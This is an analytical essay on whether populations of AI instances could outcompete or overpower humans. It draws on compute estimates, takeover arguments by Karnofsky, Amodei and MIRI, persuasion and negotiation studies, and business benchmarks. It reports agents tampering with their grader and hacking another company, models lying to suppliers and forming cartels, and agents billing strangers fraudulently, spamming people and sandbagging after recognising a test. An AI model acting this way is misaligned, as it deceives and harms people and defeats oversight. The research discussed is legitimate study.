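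01.me's *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* (2026) gives a much lower estimate of 6.8 million AI workers worldwide in early 2026. It assumed a 40-hour week for each AI worker and left half of commercial capacity idle to handle peaks in demand. One of its three methods started from what customers were paying AI companies, about $90 billion a year. Li and Bye count what future hardware could run, whether or not anyone has work for it, and they acknowledge that there may be a glut.

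The number of chips is easier to estimate than the computing each instance would need. Nobody knows how much an instance would need to match a person across a whole job, because no model does that yet. In Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy* (October 2025), the estimated number of digital workers falls about 500-fold if each worker's needs are based on the computing power of a human brain. With a range that wide, the AI population could be smaller than a city's or larger than a continent's.

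Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* finds that the world's raw computing power rose 2.6-fold, while its capacity to run agents grew nearly twice as much because each unit of computing now supports more agents. The human population, by comparison, grows by about 1% a year. But demand has grown even faster than capacity, according to *Is a compute crunch coming?* (Sevilla, 2026). TSMC, which makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, planned to spend up to $56 billion on expansion in 2026, and Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch* reports that its customers were still asking for more. While chips are this scarce, an instance that does research uses chips that could have served a customer.

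### Karnofsky's numbers and Amodei's country

Holden Karnofsky made the best-known argument from numbers in Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*. He assumed that around 2036 someone builds an AI system that can do whatever a person working remotely can do, and no more. Training it takes 10^30 arithmetic operations, and running it takes 10^14 per second. The hardware that trained the system could then perform

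10^30 ÷ 10^14 = 10^16 seconds of work,

or about 300 million years. The owner could run some 300 million copies for a year each. That is over a hundred times the personnel of the US armed forces, though only 5–10% of the world's working-age population. Karnofsky expects growth to do the rest, as the copies earn money to rent more hardware and find ways to run more copies on the hardware they have.

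The result depends only on the ratio between the computing assumed for training and the computing assumed for running each copy. If training took ten thousand times less computing and running a copy took the same amount, the hardware would support only about 30,000 copies for a year. This limit matters less because AI companies can run a model on far more chips than they trained it on. Li and Bye estimate tens of millions of agents or more from chip production, without assuming anything about training.

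Karnofsky's other assumption, that AI systems would coordinate against people, is more doubtful. He sets aside why they would do this. If they did, it would be reasonable to compare all the world's instances with humanity. He says a balance of power between companies and governments wouldn't help, since what matters is the total for each side. But if instances mostly do what their various owners ask, a hundred million of them make up many rival workforces, and their number is a measure of their owners' strength.

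In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Dario Amodei imagines a model smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, running as millions of instances that each absorb information and act at 10 to 100 times human speed. He calls this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" and asks what a national security adviser should think if 50 million such people appeared somewhere in the world around 2027. He answers that the country would have a fairly good chance of taking over the world if it chose to, but he rejects the view that it inevitably would. Unlike Karnofsky's argument, which requires only ordinary competence, Amodei's depends on a general lead over humans that AI systems still lacked in late 2026.

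A million AI instances that work at ten times human speed and never stop supply as many hours of thinking as 42 million full-time employees. Amodei adds that the physical world, or slow software, may hold them back. If a project is 90% thinking and 10% waiting for experiments, thinking a hundred times faster makes the whole project only about nine times faster, because the waiting takes as long as before. If half the project is waiting, faster thinking can't even double its speed. Speed would therefore help AI systems far more in mathematics, software or financial trading than in growing crops or testing drugs on patients.

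### What a finished task costs

The human brain runs on roughly 20 watts, a figure long used to show how inefficient computers are. A coding agent on the newest chips (GB300) now uses slightly less, according to the AgentPerf figures. The brain also needs a body, which uses about 100 watts day and night, including the 128 hours a week when a full-time employee isn't working. A person therefore uses about 420 watt-hours of food energy per hour of work, compared with 16 for the agent on GB300 chips and 385 on H200 chips. An agent that needs ten attempts at an hour's work would use 160 watt-hours on GB300 chips, still less than the person. These figures exclude the energy used to train the model and to raise the employee.

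The gap is narrower in money than in energy. At ten cents per kilowatt-hour, 16 watts costs a little over a dollar a month. If feeding and housing a person costs $1,500 a month, an illustrative figure for a rich country, that is about $9 for each working hour. But electricity is a small part of the price of AI, since customers also pay for chips, buildings and the developer's profit. Willison calculates that the 300 billion tokens OpenAI's agents produced in September, across all the problems they attempted, would have cost $15 million at public prices for GPT-6 Astra. At the same rate, an agent on the problem they solved would have cost around $7 an hour, which is nearly as much as a person's food and housing but far less than a mathematician's salary.

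An hour of an agent's time is worth little if the work is wrong. A better measure is

cost per finished task = (cost of an attempt + cost of checking it) ÷ chance of success.

Suppose an AI agent's attempt at a task costs $10, having a person check the result costs $40, and half of the attempts succeed. Each finished task then costs $100. Making the agent free to run would lower this only to $80, while making it perfectly reliable would lower it to $50. If only one in five attempts succeeded, each finished task would cost $250, and hiring a person to do it for $200 would be cheaper.

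People can remain employed even when AI is cheap, partly because they often have to step in on longer work. Milkweed, in *Compute as People*, puts the cost of AI at less than a tenth of a software engineer's, but only on tasks that models could complete reliably. The investor Tomasz Tunguz, citing OpenAI figures, writes that more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks over the previous six months still needed human help.

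The cost of having an AI system attempt a task is falling fast. A September 2026 study by Emberson and Roodman, listed in Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*, found that the price of a given level of performance on five benchmarks had dropped about 47% per quarter since 2023, or thirteenfold a year. Human checking isn't getting cheaper nearly as fast, so unless machines take over the checking too, it will soon make up almost all the cost of many tasks.

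### Ten thousand agents on one problem

OpenAI's September effort is the best public example of what a large team of copies can do. About 10,000 agents worked on whether the Navier–Stokes equations, the standard description of how fluids move, can break down, with speeds in the fluid growing without limit in a finite time. The problem had been open for roughly 90 years. Within 88 hours of the first agents starting, they had proved that the equations can break down in this way. That is up to 880,000 hours of agent time, as many hours as one person would work full-time in about 440 years. GPT-6 Astra then took another 17 hours to write the proof in a form that a computer could check. OpenAI executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026).

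Coordinating so many workers is hard whether they are people or programs, because the number of pairs who might need to talk grows roughly with the square of the team's size. A hundred agents form 4,950 pairs, and 10,000 form about 50 million. OpenAI's agents sent 2.7 million messages while working on Navier–Stokes, about three per agent per hour, so most pairs can't have messaged each other directly.

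OpenAI's researchers did some of the organising. They divided the agents into groups that could communicate internally, and asked some groups to prove that the equations' solutions are always well behaved and others to prove that they aren't. A team of nearly 100 agents had already settled a related question, for fluids without viscosity, in about 50 hours. The researchers took this as a sign of where to concentrate, so they moved agents over from other problems and gave them the result. Later they used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to collect the most useful findings from each group and pass them to the others.

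So 10,000 copies can work productively on one goal, at least when the goal is precise and a computer can check the answer. OpenAI doesn't report how a team of 1,000 would have done on the same problem, so it's unclear how much the other 9,000 agents added. Running a company is also very different from producing a proof, because a company's goals conflict and its strategy for the year can't be verified in 17 hours.

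### Shared errors and shared failures

A human team catches mistakes partly because its members differ. If five reviewers each overlook a flaw 20% of the time, independently, all five will miss it about once in 3,000 cases. Copies of one model are not independent. If something in their training makes them all miss the flaw in 10% of cases, the team will miss it at least 10% of the time, even with a million reviewers. The same problem weakens the earlier calculation in which 500 attempts were almost certain to include a correct answer. Giving groups different instructions, as OpenAI did, restores some variety but can't remove a blind spot in the weights.

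Bad conduct can also spread through a team of copies, so a tendency that might appear in a few members of a human workforce can appear in hundreds of copies at once. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) describes a 2026 test at OpenAI in which roughly 1,200 agents put much of their effort into understanding, fooling or tampering with the system that graded them. About 700 took part in breaking into the live systems of Hugging Face, another AI company.

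Instances that share weights, chips or a power supply can also stop together. Lo and Zhao assume this in their model of AI populations and don't measure how often it happens. A faulty update or a power cut at one site could halt millions of instances, while no comparable event would stop millions of people working in different towns. Karnofsky grants that humans could sharply reduce the number of AIs by attacking or shutting down the few places where most of the servers are. He thinks a hostile population would therefore try to secure property of its own before showing itself.

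Copies have one advantage over people here in that stopping them need not be permanent. As long as one file of weights survives, anyone with enough chips can restart the whole population. Humans still do much of this restarting, and Lo and Zhao argue that this can favour AI systems that have been useful to people, provided that people can tell which ones those are.

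## Contests against opponents who adapt: games, persuasion, negotiation and business

Unlike a mathematical problem, a competitor changes tactics. The third premise, that an AI lead turns into resources, therefore depends on how well AI systems do against opponents who bargain with them, copy them and look for their weak points.

### From a skill gap to a win

Chess players measure skill with the Elo system, which gives every player a rating and predicts results from the difference between two ratings. If one player's rating is D points higher, that player's expected score per game, counting a win as 1 and a draw as ½, is

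expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

Two equally rated players each have an expected score of 0.5 per game. A rating lead of 100 points raises the stronger player's expected score to 0.64, a lead of 400 to 0.91, and a lead of 800 to 0.99. A small lead matters more in a long match. Someone who wins 64% of games, with no draws, would win a best-of-25 match more than nine times in ten.

The stronger player's advantage depends on the game as well as the players. Luck reduces it, so a poker champion can lose to a beginner over an evening. In some games, more intelligence eventually stops helping. A careful child can avoid losing at noughts and crosses, however intelligent the machine they are playing.

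The effect of a small advantage also depends on whether gains carry over from one round to the next. Suppose two investors start with equal fortunes, and one fortune grows by 1% relative to the other in each round. After 100 rounds the ratio between them is 1.01^100, or about 2.7, and the faster investor holds 73% of their combined wealth. After 500 rounds the ratio is about 145, and the slower investor holds less than 1%. In chess, both players start every game with a full set of pieces, so a player who expects 50.5 points from every hundred games keeps the same slight advantage no matter how many games they play.

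An advantage compounds only if it lasts and the winnings can be reinvested profitably. If the slower investor copies the faster one's method after 20 rounds, the ratio between them stops growing at 1.22. And the owner of a single vending machine can't double its sales by buying twice as many crisps.

### Superhuman at Go, and beatable

The Elo formula assumes that a single number describes each player's strength, so if Ann usually beats Bob and Bob usually beats Carol, Ann should beat Carol even more often. This assumption can fail in games like rock-paper-scissors, where someone who always plays rock breaks even against opponents who choose at random but loses every game to anyone who notices the habit. A high average score is a poor guide to a player's *exploitability*, which is how badly it can lose to an opponent who has studied its weaknesses.

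The best-known demonstration comes from the board game Go. KataGo is a freely available program that learned mostly by playing against itself, and it is far stronger than any professional. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave, Tseng and colleagues (2023) trained another program solely to beat a frozen copy of KataGo. The attacking program won more than 97% of its games, even when KataGo had enough computing time to play at a superhuman level. It lures KataGo into building a ring of connected stones, then slowly surrounds and captures the ring. KataGo doesn't detect the danger until it is too late to escape.

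The attacking program is otherwise a poor Go player, and amateurs who would have no chance against KataGo beat it easily. Yet its 97% score against KataGo would imply an Elo rating about 600 points higher than KataGo's. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and one of the paper's co-authors, also learned the trick and won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo-based program without computer assistance during play.

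KataGo's developers responded by adding positions from such attacks to its training. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean, Pelrine and colleagues (2024) tested that repair and two of their own: repeated rounds of attack and retraining, and a different type of neural network. Some of these defences worked against known attacks, but newly trained attackers won 91% of games against KataGo's own repair, 81% against the repeatedly retrained version and 78% against the new type of network. Most of the reliable new attacks were variations on the ring. These failures matter more because Go should be an easy place to fix such a weakness, since its rules never change and practice games are easy to generate.

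These results give humans some hope of beating a system that is better than they are on average. The attackers, though, practised over an enormous number of games against an opponent that couldn't learn from its losses. A real contest might not offer those advantages, and in a war nobody could practise that many times. However, a developer that holds a model's weights can practise on copies of the model offline, and a trick that works on one copy will probably work on the rest.

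People can be exploited too. It took a computer to find KataGo's weakness, and a system that had practised on enough humans might find similar weaknesses in us.

### Persuading people

*Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders* (Schoenegger, Salvi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) had 1,242 people take part in an online quiz. Some quiz takers chatted with a human persuader and others with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which tried to steer them towards either the right answer or a wrong one, as the human persuaders did. Quiz takers earned bonuses for accuracy, and human persuaders earned them for persuading. People went along with Claude about 67.5% of the time and with the humans about 60%. When Claude argued for wrong answers, it lowered accuracy by around 15 percentage points, roughly twice as much as the human persuaders did.

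The 7.6-point difference is modest for a single conversation. Across a million conversations, it would mean about 76,000 more people persuaded, and a model can hold that many far more easily than a human can. The human persuaders were motivated by bonuses but weren't professionals, and the quiz takers had only a small bonus at stake.

In *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro, Gallotti and colleagues (2025) assigned 900 people to debate social and political questions live with either another person or GPT-4. They gave some of the debaters basic facts about their opponent, such as age, education and political affiliation. With those facts, GPT-4 was the more persuasive debater in 64% of the cases where human and machine were not equally persuasive, which is equivalent to an Elo lead of about 100 points. Without the facts, GPT-4 had no clear advantage, and human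 debaters gained nothing from having them.

Professionals are harder to beat. In an experiment with 4,955 people, Hackenburg, Ibrahim, Tappin and colleagues (2025) found that GPT-4's written political messages were about as persuasive overall as those of human persuasion experts, and more persuasive on some issues. These models are all several generations old, and the gap has probably widened since. Training can also make a model more persuasive without making it generally more capable. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin, Hewitt and colleagues, 2025) found that specialised training raised persuasiveness by up to 51%, and that the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate.

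Participants in these persuasion experiments are never asked to give up anything they badly want to keep, so changing their minds about a quiz question is weak evidence that an AI system could persuade them to hand over a company or a password.

### People persuading machines

People can also influence AI systems. In Project Vend, which began in 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, an AI safety evaluation company, had the model Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The model chose the stock, set the prices and talked to customers over the company's messaging system, while Andon Labs staff did the physical work. The customers were Anthropic employees, who immediately tried to make it misbehave.

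The shop lost money, partly because customers talked the model into discounts. The model handed out discount codes, let people lower prices it had already quoted, and gave away some goods, including a tungsten cube. When an employee pointed out that nearly all its customers were getting the staff discount, the model agreed and announced that it would stop, but it was offering discounts again within days. It also ignored an offer of $100 for a six-pack of soft drinks that it could have bought online for $15. Anthropic suspected that training the model to be helpful had made it too willing to grant requests.

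Later systems were much harder to fool. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine*, describes a test in which about 25 Fortune journalists tried to break an Andon Labs purchasing agent called Vendo. One of them forged a letter on hotel stationery that mentioned senior Fortune staff by name, and Vendo rejected it. Dozens of simultaneous requests caused more trouble. Vendo lost track of several orders, recorded purchases it hadn't made, and then ordered everything the night before the event.

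Lukas Petersson, co-founder of Andon Labs, told Fortune that after a year of running the office vending machine, "I don't actually think humans can do much better." He has an obvious interest in saying so, but he also said that simple operations suit AI best and that Andon's café and shop were messier.

### Bargaining between unequal agents

The cleanest evidence about negotiation comes from an experiment in which AI systems represented both sides. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a week-long market for the personal belongings of 69 employees, each with $100 to spend. Claude asked the employees what they wanted to sell, what they might buy and how their agent should behave. The agents then posted listings, haggled and closed deals without consulting anyone. They made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total.

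Anthropic ran the market four times in parallel and honoured the deals from only one run. In two of the runs, every employee had an agent based on Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model. In the other two, each employee had an even chance of getting Opus or Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model. Nobody knew which model they had. Because the same people sold the same belongings in every run, Anthropic could estimate how much the model mattered.

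Employees with Opus completed about two more deals each than those with Haiku (p = 0.001, so a difference this large would arise about once in a thousand times if the model made no difference). For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. These differences were about 13% and 12% of the average price, which was $20.05. In one case, the same buyer paid $65 for a broken folding bike when Opus was selling it and $38 when Haiku was.

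The bargaining instructions people gave their agents mattered much less. Aggressive instructions had no statistically significant effect on the chance of a sale or on what buyers paid. Sellers who gave them got higher prices, but mainly because they had asked for more to begin with.

The people with the weaker model mostly did not notice. Employees rated the fairness of Opus deals 4.05 on average and Haiku deals 4.06, where 4 meant perfectly fair. Of the 28 people who had Haiku in one mixed run and Opus in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results. With so few people, that split could reflect chance or a real preference that the survey was too small to confirm.

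Losers are less likely to adapt if they don't know they lost. A Go player knows who won and can study the game afterwards, but someone whose agent sells a bike for $38 never sees another agent's $65 sale and has no reason to switch. If the gap persisted over many trades and the winners reinvested their gains, it could compound for a long time before anyone objected.

The experiment doesn't show how humans would do against Opus, because no humans negotiated. The participants were also colleagues trading things they no longer wanted, with little reason to be ruthless. Those who got bad deals were still usually better off than with no deal, because they had given their agents price limits.

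### A simulated year in business

Running a business combines negotiation with planning, pricing and tracking stock. Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* tests all of these in a simulation. An agent starts with $500 and a vending machine in San Francisco, and has one simulated year to make as much money as it can. It finds wholesalers, orders by email, sets prices and pays $2 a day for the location. Some suppliers overcharge or switch the terms of a deal, others go out of business, and customers may demand refunds at any time. One run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages.

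The newest balances come from *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a mid-November report by the Chinese technology outlet 新智元. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon finished the year with $16,484 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with $15,515. Claude Fable 5.2 leads Epoch's index of general capability but came twelfth, with $9,628.

Fable did poorly partly because it recognised the test. It recalled from the benchmark's published paper that every product had a programmed base level of sales and response to price. When a supplier went bankrupt, it suspected a trap. It placed orders too small to qualify for wholesale prices, bargained weakly and paid about 40% more than other models for the same goods. Andon Labs attributes only part of the poor result to this caution, but the score is still a questionable guide to how Fable would treat real customers, because it doubted that the ones in the test existed.

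Even the best balance is far below what seems possible. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* gives Andon Labs' estimate that a strong human strategy could reach roughly $63,000, nearly four times Gemini's total. That figure is calculated, not a real person's score, so it doesn't prove that people would beat the models. Before Gemini's result, the best score had been rising by about $822 a month. At that rate, models would need almost five more years to reach $63,000, though straight-line forecasts of AI progress have been poor.

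In the simulation's competitive version, the Vending-Bench Arena, several agents run machines at the same location. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports how three models did alone and against one another.

| Model | Balance alone | Balance in the Arena | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | $10,530 | −27% |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | $7,930 | −25% |
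| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | $8,094 | −12% |

The model that did best alone also did best against the others, winning three of the four games. But its balance fell more under competition than the others' did, both in dollars and as a percentage, and its lead over Opus 5.5 shrank from about $5,200 to $2,400. Grok's lead over Opus disappeared, although a difference of $164 after four games could easily be luck.

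All three models lied to suppliers. Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the model could see the true figure or its reasoning shows that it made the number up on purpose. In one run, Opus 5.5 multiplied the prices it had paid by about 0.79 and told a new supplier that its previous distributor had charged the lower amounts. In another, it quoted a discount that its current supplier had refused, and the new supplier matched it. GPT-6 Sol kept goods that nobody had charged it for. Grok 4.7 wrote in its own notes that its policy was to hide duplicate shipments.

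Some models also colluded with rivals. Claude Opus 5 proposed or joined price cartels in all six of its Arena games, then cheated on its partners. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that it broke 11 truces, compared with two for a GPT model and one for the Chinese model Kimi, and that it paid customers $8.54 in refunds over the six games. It identified price-fixing as a possible violation of American competition law, but later moved towards similar arrangements anyway. Its successor, Opus 5.5, considered collusion about thirty times and rejected it each time.

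The more ruthless models did not consistently make more money. GPT-6 Astra never lied, according to Andon Labs, and made more than any of the three models that did. Grok 4.7 misbehaved in more ways than Opus 5.5 or GPT-6 Sol and finished well behind Sol. Lying may still have raised the liars' own scores, since at least one invented quote got a real discount. It would be riskier in a real market, because suppliers talk to each other and can sue.

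### Real customers

On 5 December 2026, Andon Labs published *Make Me a Million-Bench* (MMM-Bench), a test in which AI systems invent businesses and compete to make the largest profit, using real money. Three models each ran five businesses for 77 hours, with $1,000 in starting capital per business, a bank account, a debit card, web hosting and the ability to create sub-agents (Faisal, 2026, *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*). The rules banned unsolicited messages to strangers and required delivery within 24 hours. Every business had to offer something that customers couldn't get just by asking a chatbot.

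| Model | Sales | Revenue | Average loss per business |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $0 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $698 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $128 | $256 |

All 15 businesses lost money, $2,742 altogether, not counting the cost of running the models. Astra came first because it spent the least. It advertised little, turned away paying customers because it read the delivery rule too strictly, and won, in Andon Labs' words, by "calculating that doing nothing was the most profitable strategy". Andon Labs thought Astra based this conclusion more on pessimism than on data, according to 新智元's *AI开15家真公司77小时12单无一盈利* (2026). Astra was still right about the ranking, since a business that spent nothing would have beaten all 15.

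Fable came closer to running a viable business than its loss suggests. Most of its revenue came from energy-code reports for builders and same-day programmes for funerals, which are sensible products for a business that has to deliver within a day. All its sales came through Google advertisements, and 1.7% of the people who clicked bought something, compared with about 4% for a typical business run by people. Judging by its revenue and losses, Fable spent around $1,710. With the same clicks and a 4% rate, it would have taken in about $1,640 and nearly broken even, not counting any extra cost of filling the orders or the cost of running the model itself.

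A similar experiment three months earlier had gone worse. Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) describes giving seven models $300 and a computer each, with instructions to make as much money as possible in 72 hours. None of them made any money. Qwen 3.8 billed strangers more than $12,000 for work it hadn't done, and Bottleneck Labs immediately cancelled the bills. Grok 4.5 collected about 780 job seekers' email addresses and spammed them, and another model was idle for over 40 hours. The agents used about $2,800 of computing and spent $360 on everything else. The two tests had different models and rules, so the better result in December is at most weak evidence that models had improved.

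The gap between Astra's $15,515 in the simulation and its successor's zero sales in reality is weak evidence that simulated success means little, because the simulation lasted a year and the real test just over three days. Few human founders turn a profit in their first few days. Neither real-money experiment included human teams with the same budget and deadline, which would have been the obvious way to judge how badly the models did.

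The more important difference is that the simulation supplies the demand. The agent already has a machine, a location and a formula that sends it customers, and only has to serve them cheaply. In MMM-Bench, the models first had to find something that strangers wanted to buy from them, and uninterested people could ignore the advertisements. Project Vend also had customers from the start, which may be one reason the office vending machine improved so much within a year.

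Failure is cheap for AI businesses, though. MMM-Bench businesses lost $183 on average, so a hundred failures would cost about $18,000 plus computing. A human entrepreneur can rarely afford to fail that many times. If the owner then found a formula that worked, they could use it in as many copies of the business as the market could support and reinvest the profits. But rivals with access to the same model could find or copy the formula, bid up the price of the same advertisements, and compete away much of the profit before the owner could reinvest it.

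## Whether greater intelligence brings greater power

The best-known argument that AI would overpower humans compares humans with gorillas. Gorillas are stronger, but they survive only where humans let them, because humans are more intelligent. If machines became more intelligent than humans, human survival would likewise depend on the machines. The argument holds only if intelligence is what gave humans their power and would do the same for machines.

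### MIRI's case

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation that wants superintelligent AI delayed for a long time, has developed this argument at length. MIRI's *The Problem* (2024) describes the danger as a system that behaves like "a new intelligent species", far cleverer than humans and indifferent to them. It would use the planet in ways that people couldn't survive, giving them no more thought than builders give the crabgrass on a construction site.

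MIRI borrows Stuart Russell's comparison of the world to a larger chessboard, on which machines may one day make better moves than people. Russell co-wrote the most widely used AI textbook. The chess program Stockfish takes its opponent's pieces because that helps it win, not out of hatred. MIRI thinks people would do even worse against machines in the world than they do in chess, because the world offers many more possible moves.

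As a minimum, MIRI imagines a small nation of brilliant scientists who work around the clock at 10,000 times human speed. They would do about 200 years of scientific thinking every week, and would win a war for the same reason a modern army would beat an eleventh-century one.

Part of the case that greater intelligence brings greater power is true by definition. MIRI defines superintelligence as AI that substantially surpasses humans in all capacities, "including economic, scientific, and military ones". A system with superior military capacity would probably win a war against humans, but the definition doesn't show that a system that only thinks better than humans would gain that capacity.

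The philosopher Magnus Vinding, in *Why Altruists Should Perhaps Not Prioritize Artificial Intelligence*, complains that writers on superintelligence often switch between two meanings of intelligence, cognitive ability and the ability to achieve goals in general. If everyone woke up tomorrow with an IQ of 200, their cars would go no faster and their power stations would produce no more electricity. Better engineers could improve the machines, but Vinding puts most engines and power plants at 15% to 40% of the maximum efficiency physically possible, so their efficiency could double only a couple of times. The engineers could also build more power stations, but that would take steel, land and time.

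How much power would greater intelligence give an AI that starts with little else? A review on the law and policy site Lawfare lists whether a hostile AI would defeat humanity as one of three questions left unsettled by a book by MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares.

### Brains and accumulated culture

David Chapman, in the online book *Better without AI*, objects that humans were no more powerful than chimpanzees for hundreds of thousands of years. Chapman says the technologies that made humans more powerful began to accumulate only a few thousand years ago, apparently through culture rather than an increase in innate intelligence. The industrial revolution almost certainly didn't depend on cleverer brains either.

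Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, compares two imaginary people. Alice is a stone-age genius who might struggle all day to get a pot of water. Bob is an average American today who can order drinks, furniture and electronics from across the oceans. Grace argues that Bob's power comes from intelligence, but mostly from that of Alice and the generations after her.

Chapman's dates are probably too late. Accumulated culture goes back at least hundreds of thousands of years and perhaps millions, according to a passage in the economist Brad DeLong's newsletter. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich told Harvard Magazine (2023) that cultural and genetic evolution have been entwined for more than a million years, and that natural selection favoured the capacity for culture. That makes it hard to credit culture instead of brains, since human brains evolved partly to acquire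 culture. A chimpanzee raised in a human home would not acquire it as fully as a person does.

The history still weakens the species argument, because it suggests that a clever mind achieves very little on its own. But a language model begins with a large share of what people have ever written down, and its copies can exchange findings within minutes. Grace herself guesses that AI systems will easily beat people at absorbing humanity's stock of knowledge and at coordinating. If so, the importance of culture would put AI in a stronger position than a comparison of individual minds suggests.

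For now, though, people control much of how AI systems accumulate knowledge. Agents can share notes, but developers decide whether to train a model on them. Some knowledge also isn't written down. The newsletter Noahpinion gives the example of Zeiss, a German company that makes mirrors for the most advanced chipmaking machines. If one of these mirrors were the size of Germany, its biggest bump would be a millimetre high. Nobody at Zeiss could write down how the company does it, because the method consists of countless small tricks spread among its employees. According to Noahpinion, AI could learn such tricks from sensors and from workers wearing smart glasses. This would require the factory's cooperation.

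Grace also warns against comparing one machine with a whole society. The Manhattan Project took about 100,000 people several years, even with the mathematician John von Neumann working on it. A single system somewhat cleverer than von Neumann shouldn't be expected to build better weapons than a country can. Tens of millions of instances might, if they worked on the same project. But Grace expects that by default they would do what most people do and sell their work into the general economy, where anyone can buy the results. The proceeds would go to the systems' owners. AI would then make society much more powerful without giving the AI systems themselves anything.

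### Authority and trust

Patel (2026) argues in *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power* that the two are not closely linked, pointing out that "the physicists are not running the world". Patel suspects that extreme power correlates more with height than with skill at abstract reasoning. On this view, Donald Trump is powerful because hundreds of millions of people regard the American government as legitimate and that government gives its president a great deal of authority.

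Grace's rough figures suggest that people with an IQ of 130 earn about $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than people of average IQ, which is a comfortable advantage but far from domination. Elected politicians are only slightly more intelligent than their voters. Grace doubts that these effects look small just because humans are so alike in intelligence, since people differ enormously in some mental skills. The best and worst chess players are about 2,000 Elo points apart, while the gap between an amateur and someone moving at random may be anywhere from 400 to 2,800 points.

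These comparisons show that intelligence is far from sufficient for power, but they don't show that it is unimportant. One of Patel's readers asks whether someone with an IQ of 70 could become president. Leaders also have clever people working for them, so their own test scores understate how much intelligence goes into their decisions.

Patel accepts that intelligence matters a lot for groups. Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine, died in poverty, but a country with many people like him built a global empire. Patel therefore expects automated companies to outcompete other companies in the ordinary capitalist way, rather than a single AI to outthink everyone.

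Another reader replies that a single AI is already a group, since it can copy itself and share its memories and weights. This reply holds only if the copies pursue a common aim instead of working for rival owners.

People could also choose to give AI systems authority. They already do on a small scale. For example, Anthropic employees let AI agents sell their belongings without consulting them. MIRI expects a hostile superintelligence to exploit this willingness by making itself indispensable before it acts.

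However, people who delegate authority can take it back. An agent that runs a company's payroll loses control of it when someone cancels the agent's password. Presidents similarly depend on other people to carry out their orders. An AI system could escape this dependence if machines under its control carried out its orders, or if shutting it down became so costly that nobody would do it. MIRI expects that cost to rise as AI becomes entangled with the global economy.

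Distrust may slow the handover of work to AI systems. Grace notes that employers can't verify what an AI system values, so they have a reason to prefer a slightly worse worker whom they understand. That reason weakens as the difference in performance grows.

### People with good tools

Grace argues that an independent AI agent should be compared with a person using the best available AI tools, rather than with an unaided person. An agent that paints pictures would have been far faster than an artist in 2015, but hardly faster than one using the image generators of late 2022. An agent can still keep the final goal in view at every step, and it doesn't lose time passing work between a person and their tools. But Grace is unsure whether keeping the goal in view matters much, and expects the lost time to matter least in large, important tasks, just as the seconds it takes to find a calculator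 don't matter to someone buying a house. If tools keep the gap between people and agents small, there is less pressure to give agents control.

Researchers have tested part of this argument by comparing people working with AI against people alone and AI alone. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. They measured differences with Hedges' g, which is roughly the gap between two average scores divided by the scores' standard deviation, or typical spread.

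Teams of a person and an AI outperformed people working alone by an average of 0.64 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, the average team did better than about 74% of unaided people. But the teams did worse than the better partner alone, by 0.23 standard deviations. When the person was better than the AI, the team outperformed that person by 0.46, but when the AI was better, adding the person made the result worse by 0.54.

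One of the pooled studies shows both patterns, using the same experimental design for each task:

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to overrule an AI system. But experts can misjudge this too. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites an experiment in which AI predictions failed to improve radiologists' average performance because the radiologists gave them too little weight.

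Most of the AI in those experiments was not generative, so the results might have been out of date. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (October 2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, reported on an almost entirely different set of 420 papers, all about generative AI. As before, teams beat people working alone, by 0.53, but did worse than the better partner alone, by 0.35. The second figure comes from only 171 of the 1,955 results, because most experiments never tested the AI alone. AI agents also did nearly all the searching and data extraction, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. Still, it would be surprising if errors in that work had reproduced the earlier finding by chance.

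Grace could fairly reply that a person can always match the AI by accepting its answer. In the hotel experiment, that would have raised the team's score from 69% to 73%. But then the person contributes nothing, and the AI in effect makes the decision. People had the final say in more than 95% of the systems in the 2024 study, and this tended to reduce accuracy when the AI was better at the task than the person. An employer who cares about accuracy therefore has a reason to take the final say away from people. The evidence supports Grace's argument for tasks that people still do better than AI, but counts against it for other tasks, which become more numerous every year.

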